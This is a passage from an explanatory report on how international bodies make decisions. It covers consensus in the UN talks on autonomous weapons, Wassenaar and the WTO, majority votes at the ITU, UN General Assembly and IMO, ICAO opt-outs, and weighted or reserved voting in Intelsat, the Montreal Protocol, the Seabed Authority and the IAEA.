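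Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Thöni told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the substitute as "develop", while the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives it as "elaborate", the verb the UN's disarmament chief also used.

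The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews reports that it could be a binding protocol.

| | General Assembly First Committee, October 2026 | CCW review conference, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States with a say | All 193 UN members | 128 parties |
| Decision procedure | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Positions | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | About 100 for binding rules, several military powers against |
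| Result | A call for negotiations, which binds nobody | A two-year mandate, with the instrument's legal force undecided |

#### Did consensus weaken the result?

The number of supporters suggests that the consensus rule prevented treaty negotiations. If all of the roughly 100 supporters were parties to the convention, they had enough votes to open negotiations by a two-thirds majority (86 of 128) or even a three-quarters majority (96). Instead, the parties have still not settled whether the instrument should be binding, a question they put off in 2023 and that may remain open until 2028. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quoted one of the organisation's directors accusing some states of "weaponizing" consensus to cause years of stalemate.

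The convention's longer record supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than critics suggest. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays a *Guardian* report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. However, the CCW adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, and its parties agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people. Consensus has therefore allowed binding limits on a weapon when the major powers were willing to give it up.

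Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps the countries that build autonomous weapons in the negotiations. At the September meeting, India valued the CCW for bringing together major military powers and a wider membership, and South Korea said that work without all the major states would be less effective. Both are reluctant to accept strict rules, but South Africa, which wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, also warned against moving the talks outside the CCW. States negotiated their treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that way, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

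So far the military powers have had a say in the rules without accepting any. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. If Russia still thinks so in 2028, its presence will have delayed the other parties and led them to give up wording they wanted, without binding Russia to anything.

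The conduct of the United States may better support the case for keeping consensus. It had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while campaigners wanted binding rules within one year, so both sides compromised on two years with the legal question left open. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for wording everyone could accept. One diplomat quoted in CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had imposed many obstacles, but that a protocol remained possible.

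The evidence that the text was diluted is stronger, because paragraphs were deleted and a verb was replaced, while the benefit of keeping the military powers in the talks is still only a possibility. But a majority vote would not have brought the opponents closer to accepting a treaty, and the 163 votes in New York did not change the American or Russian position in the following month. The choice in November was between weak talks that included these states and stronger talks that they might have left.

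### Export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A natural response to deadlock among 128 states is to negotiate in a smaller group. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members. They agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member applies the lists through its own export licences. China is not a member, but Russia is, and it can block additions to the lists because they require consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also decides by consensus.

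The members meet in private, so outsiders seldom know who blocked what. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments had more reason to restrict sales of advanced technology, and Russia had more reason to block the restrictions. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, the European Commission referred in January 2024 to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. The EU's control list had to reflect commitments that its member states had made in treaties or in groups like Wassenaar, so a Russian objection could keep an item off the list.

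Wassenaar members still took decisions in 2025, and some of these went into the EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. The obstruction seems to have concerned particular technologies, and members could agree on less contentious ones.

Governments that wanted the blocked controls adopted them separately. In 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States each put national controls on quantum computers. In May 2025 the EU's members together confirmed their own commitments outside the Wassenaar consensus, which allowed the Commission to add EU-only entries, including quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance.

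In April 2026 the member states accepted further commitments, and in November the EU extended the controls. The earlier entries covered chips that scored at least 6,000 on a measure of peak computing power. The new ones add chips for data centres that score between 1,600 and 6,000, if their computing power is high enough relative to their area. They also cover equipment for making advanced chips.

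The EU's procedure for these updates has the opposite default from Wassenaar's. Once the Commission adopts an update, the new list takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a limited period. Each body needs a majority to object, so one reluctant government cannot stop an update at that stage.

Under parallel controls, a company in a country that has not copied the new entries can still sell the controlled item unless some other rule prevents it, a gap that a common list is meant to close. Governments must also keep their separate lists aligned as the technology changes. Still, Russia's veto of a common Wassenaar control did not protect it from the controls of the countries whose technology it might want to buy.

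Wassenaar has a third as many members as the CCW, but both decide by consensus, so one determined opponent can block either. Reducing the membership makes a veto less likely only if it removes the states that would use one. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, also required its members to agree, but they were Western allies trying to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar, which gave it a veto over controls that might later be aimed at it. A small group can avoid such a veto by lowering the voting threshold or by excluding the likely objector, though exclusion may make its rules less effective.

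### The e-commerce agreement

Some members of a large organisation can also try to make rules only for themselves. In the WTO, a "plurilateral" agreement binds only the members that join it, but adding one to the organisation's rulebook requires the consensus of all 166 members, so a country can block an agreement that would impose no duties on it.

A group of WTO members finished negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce in July 2024. It covers areas including electronic payments and consumer protection, and participants agree not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions. The group had shrunk from 91 members to 66, according to the Third World Network, which opposes the agreement. In February 2025 and again in December, the participants asked the General Council to add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook. The council could not reach consensus, according to the participants'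 declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

India was one of the main opponents. It argued that admitting such deals would let smaller groups shape the rules, according to The New Indian Express' *WTO’s Ministerial meeting ends without consensus on issues like e-commerce, IFD*. India also had a bargaining interest, since it can no longer ask for concessions in return for its consent if other members can go ahead without it. At Yaoundé, it was the only country to oppose a separate agreement on investment, reportedly for fear of losing negotiating power.

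At the same conference, the 66 participants, which account for about 70% of world trade, decided to apply the e-commerce agreement among themselves while still seeking its adoption. A European diplomat quoted in Reuters' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules* called this a message to India and others that the group would proceed if those countries used consensus to block progress.

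WTO members continued to dispute the agreement's status through the autumn of 2026. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning it, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India proposed safeguards for plurilateral agreements in September, but Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) left open whether its resistance was softening. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the European Union defended her right to do so.

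India's veto kept the agreement out of the WTO rulebook but could not stop the participants from using it, because they traded enough among themselves to make it worthwhile. Western governments could likewise control their own quantum computers and chips without Russia. States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have a harder problem, because the governments blocking the rules include those whose weapons the rules are meant to restrain.

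## Majority votes and what outvoted states do

Under majority voting, no single state can block a decision the way India did at the WTO and Russia did in the weapons talks. What the majority gains depends on the decision's legal force. A vote of 150 to 5 may create duties for all 155 states, for some of them or for none.

A majority vote often produces only a recommendation. Majorities can also adopt the text of a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires two thirds of the states present and voting at a conference to do this, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption only fixes the wording, and each state then decides whether to join. In some organisations, however, a new rule binds every member that does not opt out by a deadline. Majorities also decide an organisation's internal matters, such as appointments, budgets and adjournments, and those decisions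 take effect even if the outvoted states object.

| What the majority adopts | Effect on a state that votes no and then does nothing |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | None |
| Treaty text | None, because the state has not joined |
| Rule with an opt-out | The rule binds the state after the deadline |
| Internal decision | The decision takes effect anyway |

### The options of an outvoted state

An outvoted state may comply anyway, because it values a common rule or expects to win later votes. If it dislikes only part of a treaty, it can join with a reservation, unless the treaty forbids reservations. It can also refuse to sign, and its earlier obligations then continue.

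An outvoted state can put pressure on the organisation itself by withholding money. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. The United States, which had voted against, stopped paying its dues and lost its vote there two years later. Similarly, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly if it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). A state can therefore fall almost two years behind and still vote. Members owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the Secretary-General warned that cash could run out by July, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). Governments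 pay late for many reasons, but an organisation this short of cash cannot easily ignore a large contributor.

An outvoted state can also leave the organization. Japan lost a vote on commercial whaling in the International Whaling Commission by 41 to 27 in 2018 and left the following year. Alternatively, a state can keep its seat and take the issue to another body with more sympathetic members.

Like the threat to leave, the other forms of refusal carry more weight when the remaining members need the outvoted state.

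### The Dubai telecommunications conference

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty on the exchange of telephone and data traffic between countries. Governments wrote them in 1988, when state monopolies still ran most telephone networks. In December 2012, 151 members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, met in Dubai to revise them. Pepper and Sharp, of the network equipment company Cisco, write that the subjects debated included fraud, mobile roaming, numbering and the internet.

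The ITU normally works by consensus, and its Secretary-General had hoped to avoid divisive votes. After more than a week of stalemate, the chair, Mohamed Nasser Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, was promoting a compromise package that included a non-binding resolution. As DW quotes it, the resolution gave all governments "an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". Several Western governments objected because they wanted companies and technical bodies to keep doing most of that work. The chair asked delegations to raise their nameplates so he could gauge support, then declared the resolution adopted. Delegates disagreed about whether they had voted, and Ermert (2012) put "vote" in quotation marks in the title *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*.

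While delegates were debating whether to mention human rights in the preamble, Iran called a formal vote on adding a right of access for member states to international telecommunication services. Opponents replied that human rights belong to individuals and that a telecommunications conference should not be creating new ones, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*. The amendment passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. *WCIT*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, describes the amendment as a red line for several Western states, which already disliked the internet resolution and the provisions on spam and security.

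The United States announced that it could not sign. Britain, Canada and Australia also refused, and left before the closing ceremony, according to eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*. STL Partners, a consultancy, counted 144 states present and eligible to vote, of which 89 signed and 55 did not.

The amendment won 70% of the votes cast for or against it, but only 62% of eligible states signed the treaty. The 55 states that did not sign included at least 22 that had not voted against the amendment, and some delegations wanted to consult their governments before deciding. The majority's concessions had not persuaded these states to sign. Access Now (2013), a digital rights organisation critical of the treaty, acknowledged that the final text left out the proposals most threatening to an open internet.

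Some states protected themselves through written declarations, which the ITU published with the treaty. Argentina, for example, reserved the right to safeguard its interests if other states broke the rules or if their reservations affected its services.

The revised regulations took effect in 2015 among the states that had accepted them, while the others kept the 1988 version. STL Partners had warned that the world's telecommunications rules might split into an authoritarian and a libertarian domain. Despite the two versions, the networks stayed connected because companies on both sides continued to exchange traffic, mostly under commercial contracts. Two ITU expert groups reviewed the regulations between 2017 and 2022 without agreeing on whether to revise them again.

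On internet governance, the outvoted states largely got what they wanted. In 2016 the United States gave up its supervision of the internet's address system, but it handed the role to ICANN, a non-profit organisation in which governments mainly advise, rather than to the ITU. These states had lost little by refusing to sign, since the old regulations and private contracts already served them well. A majority has more leverage when the outvoted states need the new treaty.

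### Artificial intelligence in the General Assembly

The General Assembly at first dealt with AI by consensus. In 2024 it adopted one resolution led by the United States and another led by China, and each country supported the other's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 it agreed, again by consensus, to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where the panel presents its report, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

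The consensus ended when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert. AP reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

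The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the experts had not been chosen transparently. The Secretary-General replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Lovelace said the United States would instead support cooperation among "like-minded nations", which amounts to moving the issue outside the UN.

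This vote appointed 40 experts to the panel for three years, which the United States could have blocked alone under a consensus rule. The vote imposed no duties on any state's AI policy. The panel assesses existing research and cannot inspect laboratories or make companies disclose anything, so the American companies that build the leading models can continue as before.

The second vote was much closer. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The 13-point text supports the panel and the dialogue and affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports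 that it leaves out military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

Few of the objections reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) concern those principles. The European Union thought the draft would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy before its talks had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure, while the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. On the other side, Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in making the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no assured funding to take part in the next dialogue.

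Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and other Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure is more plausible because it implies that 183 states took part, and votes on two other texts from the same committee had 183 and 184 participants. The draft passed either way because abstentions do not count, but if there were 47, only 43% of participating states voted in favour. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

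The November vote seems to have changed very little. The panel and the dialogue already existed, and all states had accepted their creation without a vote. A recommendation influences governments by showing them what other states expect, and a text that the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan oppose does this less well than the 2025 consensus. Russia can still cite the vote as evidence that most voting states want the UN at the centre of AI policy.

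The votes also show how far the American position has moved. In 2024 the Second Committee approved its regular text on digital technology without a final vote, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. A year later the United States and Argentina voted against that year's text, while 174 states voted for it (United Nations, 2025). The United States also changed its vote on military AI from yes to no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes its delegation's warning of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control.

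*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes international commitments on AI as soft law, in which states keep the decisive role from setting the agenda to implementation. Votes therefore require little of either side. The United States lost by 115 votes in February but did not have to change any policy, and neither did most of the 117 supporters.

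### The postponed vote on shipping emissions

Losing a vote matters more when the result is binding, which gives the United States a reason to act before the vote. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 members. Its draft Net-Zero Framework combines gradually tighter emission standards for ships' fuel with a price on greenhouse gases. It would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions.

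In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Adoption, planned for October, required two thirds of the votes cast by the parties to MARPOL Annex VI, the air pollution section of the main treaty on pollution from ships. The supporters had about 80% of the votes cast in April, but if 16 of the abstaining states had voted no, the result would have been 63 to 32, just below two thirds. The opponents could therefore block the framework without persuading any supporter to change sides.

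The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that backed the framework, with measures including visa restrictions and extra port fees. At the October meeting, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The committee never voted on adopting the framework. A government that feared American retaliation could support a delay without rejecting a climate measure.

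It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Oil-exporting states had their own reasons to oppose a carbon price, and Liberia and Panama, which register many of the world's ships, also opposed the framework. The next meeting, in spring 2026, gives some indication. There, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to a count by University College London researchers in Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five countries had switched back to the framework and ten had moved from abstaining to supporting it, while only two had gone the other way. Tristan Smith, one of the researchers, noted that there was no pressure to reach a conclusion at this meeting. States could therefore support the text at less risk, so the count is a weaker guide to how they would vote.

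Even on that count the supporters had only 54%, and they would have needed 74 of 110 votes. The opponents agreed on little besides their opposition. A Japanese alternative attracted seven countries and an Argentine-led one 24. The delegates avoided a vote and kept the framework as the main negotiating text, with other proposals still on the table. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, reports that both sides presented this outcome as a success.

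The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that by September, observers thought at least two thirds of states favoured a central system for pricing and collecting payments. States had not agreed on its details, and five more days of talks in November did not settle their differences. The IMO then extended its regular committee meeting to 4 December, the day it had reserved for resuming the adjourned session. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) concludes that adoption cannot come before 2027. Since the rules take effect 16 months after adoption, ships will not have to follow them before spring 2028.

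A two-thirds rule thus gave the framework's opponents a collective veto, and a simple majority on procedure let them avoid using it openly.

### Rules that bind members unless they opt out

The IMO changed its amendment procedure because the old one hardly worked. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties. The IMO adopted six sets of them between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force, mainly because governments were slow to reply. Later conventions, including MARPOL, therefore use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment adopted by the committee takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Blocking the Net-Zero Framework this way would take objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

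A single state can also exempt itself from the amendment by objecting. This gives its shipowners only limited protection, because MARPOL's parties must not treat ships from states outside a rule more favourably than their own. A ship from an objecting state could still have to meet the standard in the ports of states that accept it. This may help explain why the United States tried to prevent adoption instead of planning to opt out.

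Civil aviation has the best-known opt-out system. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose 193 members elect a Council of 36 states. The Council adopts technical standards on matters such as pilot licensing, aircraft noise and accident investigation.

1. Specialists draft a standard, and ICAO sends it to all members for comment.
2. The Council adopts it by two thirds of its members, or 24 votes.
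3. Members then have at least three months in which to disapprove. If a majority of them do, the standard fails.
4. Otherwise it takes effect, and a state whose own rules will differ must notify ICAO, normally within 60 days of the adoption of an amendment.
5. ICAO tells the other members about the difference.

Twenty-four states can therefore set a standard for 193. A state can file a difference without anyone's permission, either because it finds the standard impracticable or because it prefers another rule. The system depends on the Chicago Convention treating a government that does nothing as having accepted the standard, whereas under an ordinary treaty that government would not be bound.

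ICAO can thus update technical rules without waiting for 193 parliaments to approve them, and a state that dislikes one standard can reject it without leaving the organisation. Pilots and airlines can look up where national practice differs from the common rule if governments report the differences, but many do not report fully. A government that files nothing may be complying, or it may lack the staff to compare its laws with thousands of standards. ICAO could not treat a lack of reports as proof of compliance, which is partly why it has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999.

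States also have a commercial reason not to opt out of ICAO standards lightly. Under the Chicago Convention, a country must recognise another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's safety oversight fell short of those standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding new services to the United States until 2023. Mexico had not been outvoted, but a state that notified ICAO of a serious departure from its standards could face the same restrictions.

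Other countries can apply that pressure because they control their own airspace and airports, and it would be weaker for a technology that people can use across borders without permission. The pressure is also uneven, because most airlines need access to the United States more than American airlines need access to any one small country.

An opt-out is least suitable where one state's departure from a rule endangers everyone else. Over the high seas, for example, no government controls the airspace, and two aircraft following different rules could collide. The Chicago Convention therefore makes ICAO's rules of the air binding there, and states cannot file differences.

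## Weighted votes, reserved seats and vetoes

When every state has one vote, a powerful state can be outvoted and then refuse to pay or join, as the United States did over UNESCO and the Dubai telecommunications treaty. Founders who need such a state often give it extra votes, a seat it cannot lose in an election, or a veto. They also need weaker states to accept the terms, so they usually give those states some way to influence or stop a decision.

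### Votes and power

Suppose a body has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. B and C are equally useful to A despite their different vote counts, because A needs only one of them to pass a proposal. B and C cannot pass anything without A.

The Banzhaf index measures voting power. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in local government. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's votes. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

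| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each. A therefore has 60% of the power and the others 20% each, although B has 49 times as many votes as C.

If the threshold rises to 52, A and C together fall one vote short. A and B are then critical in both remaining winning coalitions, so they have 50% of the voting power each and C has none. Banzhaf found a real case on the governing board of Nassau County, New York, where three of the six members held 25 of the 115 votes between them but could never change a result.

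A large member can also have more power on the index than its share of the votes suggests. The European Union has about 45% of the votes in ITER, the fusion project. It needs only one of the six other members for a simple majority, while they can win without it only if all six unite. The European Union is critical in 62 coalitions and each of the others in two, so the European Union has 84% of the power. All seven members have equal power on the many subjects for which ITER requires unanimity.

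These figures are calculated as if every coalition were equally likely. They describe what the rules allow, which may differ a good deal from how allies and rivals vote.

### Intelsat's first terms

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite communications system alone. Congress had created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries, and COMSAT ordered the first satellite before any of them had signed an agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar body for AI, explains why the US government chose a joint organisation instead of building its own system. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose system would have served mainly rich countries. Other governments would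 have to build ground stations or allow them on their territory, so the United States needed some foreign consent in any case.

The United States negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the talks out of the UN because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

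Each member's votes were based on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives that share as 60.1%, but the agreement's annex gives 61%, which fits the other terms better. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so the American share could fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or 50.6%. This matches the guaranteed minimum of about 50.5%.

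The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone, and nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percentage points. After 60 days this fell to 8.5 points, but only for some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, which left Europe with about 30.5.

| Coalition in 1964 | Share of votes | First 60 days (73.5% needed) | After 60 days, on some subjects (69.5% needed) |
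|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61% | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5% | Fails | Passes |
| United States and Europe | 91.5% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39% | Fails | Fails |

For the first 60 days, a united Europe could block an important decision by itself. After that, it also needed Canada, Australia or Japan to refuse. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, and their presence helped it once the 60 days had passed.

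If Canada, Australia and Japan voted as one bloc and Europe as another, the United States and Europe would each have 50% of the voting power in the first stage, as measured by the Banzhaf index, and the other bloc would have none. In the second stage, the United States would have 60% and the two blocs 20% each. These results match those for the three-member body at thresholds of 52 and 51. But if Canada, Australia and Japan decided separately, the United States would have 47% in the second stage, Europe 37% and the other three about 5% each. The 60-day rule therefore reduced Europe's voting power much less if the United States could not rely on the support of all three.

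Europe's position also weakened as more countries joined. Once newcomers held between 4% and 5% of the votes, they could combine with Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 points without any European support. But members made most decisions unanimously, so these coalitions mattered mainly as a threat.

### The 1973 terms and what Intelsat achieved

To reach a quick agreement in 1964, the parties promised to negotiate permanent terms later. The permanent terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and let all parties contribute to policy. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later, and the Americans tried to prolong the interim period.

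The United States accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. These suited developing countries and the American military better than the lower-orbit satellites that AT&T preferred. Intelsat chose the geostationary system while the United States still had a majority of the votes.

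Negotiations on the permanent terms began in 1969. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that formed the basis of the final draft, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. The agreements capped the American share at 40%, however much of the system the country used. They also ended COMSAT's management of the satellites, after a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

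Intelsat's new Board of Governors could pass a substantive decision in two ways. Four or more governors with two thirds of the weighted votes could approve it, or all but three of the governors could, however many weighted votes they held. Because of the second route, the United States needed three other governors to block a decision, even though its 40% of the votes was enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. Nine years earlier, it could pass ordinary decisions by itself.

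Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, while its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small. However, the United States also controlled the rockets, and a 1965 presidential memorandum barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. Intelsat progressed quickly while sharing votes with American allies, but it might have done as well under several other voting rules.

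Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Because its rules required it to charge all countries the same prices, competition in rich markets also lowered its income from poor ones. After the Cold War, the United States had less political reason to support the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Separate majorities

Intelsat's founders could agree on voting weights because they could measure telephone traffic and the Americans had a strong bargaining position. Separate majorities protect a group by requiring its support, without giving individual states different numbers of votes.

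The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows its parties to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every party, including those that vote against it. At first, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block it. In 1990, when the parties wanted China and India to join, they replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties.

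In a large body, requiring separate majorities of developing and industrial countries benefits the smaller group. Suppose 150 developing and 50 industrial countries vote on an adjustment. Under a two-thirds rule alone, the developing countries could pass it by themselves, since it needs 134 votes, and blocking it would take 67 countries. If a majority of each group is also required, at least 26 industrial countries must vote in favor, so 25 of them can block it. The requirement does not make blocking easier for the developing countries, because 67 of them can already do so and denying a majority of their own group takes 75.

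A party cannot opt out of an adjustment, although it can leave the treaty after giving a year's notice. The limits can therefore become stricter without further ratification. In 2007, for example, the parties brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

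The parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the treaty. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody has tested the separate majorities in a vote. The rule may have discouraged holdouts, who knew the others could outvote them. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it and paid developing countries to change their factories, while industry found affordable substitutes. These probably did more to secure compliance than the voting rule.

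The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, divides its 36-member Council into four chambers. Three have four members each and represent, respectively, large consumers of minerals, the main investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the minerals concerned. The developing countries elected to the remaining seats form the fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it can usually decide by a two-thirds vote, provided that no chamber has a majority against. Three states in one of the small chambers can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

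A mining application, by contrast, succeeds once the Authority's technical commission has recommended it, unless the Council votes to reject it, normally within 60 days. Rejection takes two thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. If two of the four states in the investors' chamber support the application, the other 34 Council members cannot reject it. The chambers thus protect investors from new rules and make it hard for the Council to refuse them permission to mine.

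The United States has not joined despite these protections. In its overview of voting structures, Forethought tentatively attributes this to developing countries refusing to accept weighted voting. That explanation is doubtful, because the 1994 agreement that created the chambers also guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined. The American government found the terms acceptable enough to sign, but the Senate has never voted on ratification. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

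### Reserved seats on the IAEA Board

The IAEA gives advanced nuclear states better access to its governing Board, but no additional votes once they are there.

This compromise goes back to 1956, when twelve states met in Washington to settle the draft statute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts that the original American draft reserved ten of 16 seats for the main contributors of nuclear technology and material. Burma feared a "monopoly", and India warned that the atomic age could bring a colonial situation as bad as any before. Belgium, a leading source of uranium at the time, replied that there would be no agency without the producers. The twelve states agreed on 23 seats, some allocated by capability and others by geography. When 86 states met later that year to adopt the statute, those that had negotiated this "delicate balance" were reluctant to reopen it.

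The IAEA's statute now sets out two ways to obtain one of the Board's 35 seats:

- The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. It adds the most advanced member in any of eight regions that the ten leave out. This has produced 13 designated seats.
- The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 for two years. Every region except North America has a quota, from five seats for Latin America to one for the Far East.

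An elected state cannot serve consecutive terms in the same category, but the Board can designate the same advanced states every year. These states in effect hold permanent seats. The statute does not name them, so the list can in principle follow changes in technology, whereas the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council. Change can still be slow. Members agreed in 1984 to raise the number of leading states from nine to ten to make room for China, but the amendment did not take effect until 1990.

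The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and no member has a veto. Approving the budget and choosing the Director General require a two-thirds majority. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated states cannot pass or block an ordinary decision by themselves, but they can block a budget, which takes only 12 opponents. The wealthier nuclear states therefore have more collective control over the agency's money than over its ordinary decisions.

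#### States outside the regional groups

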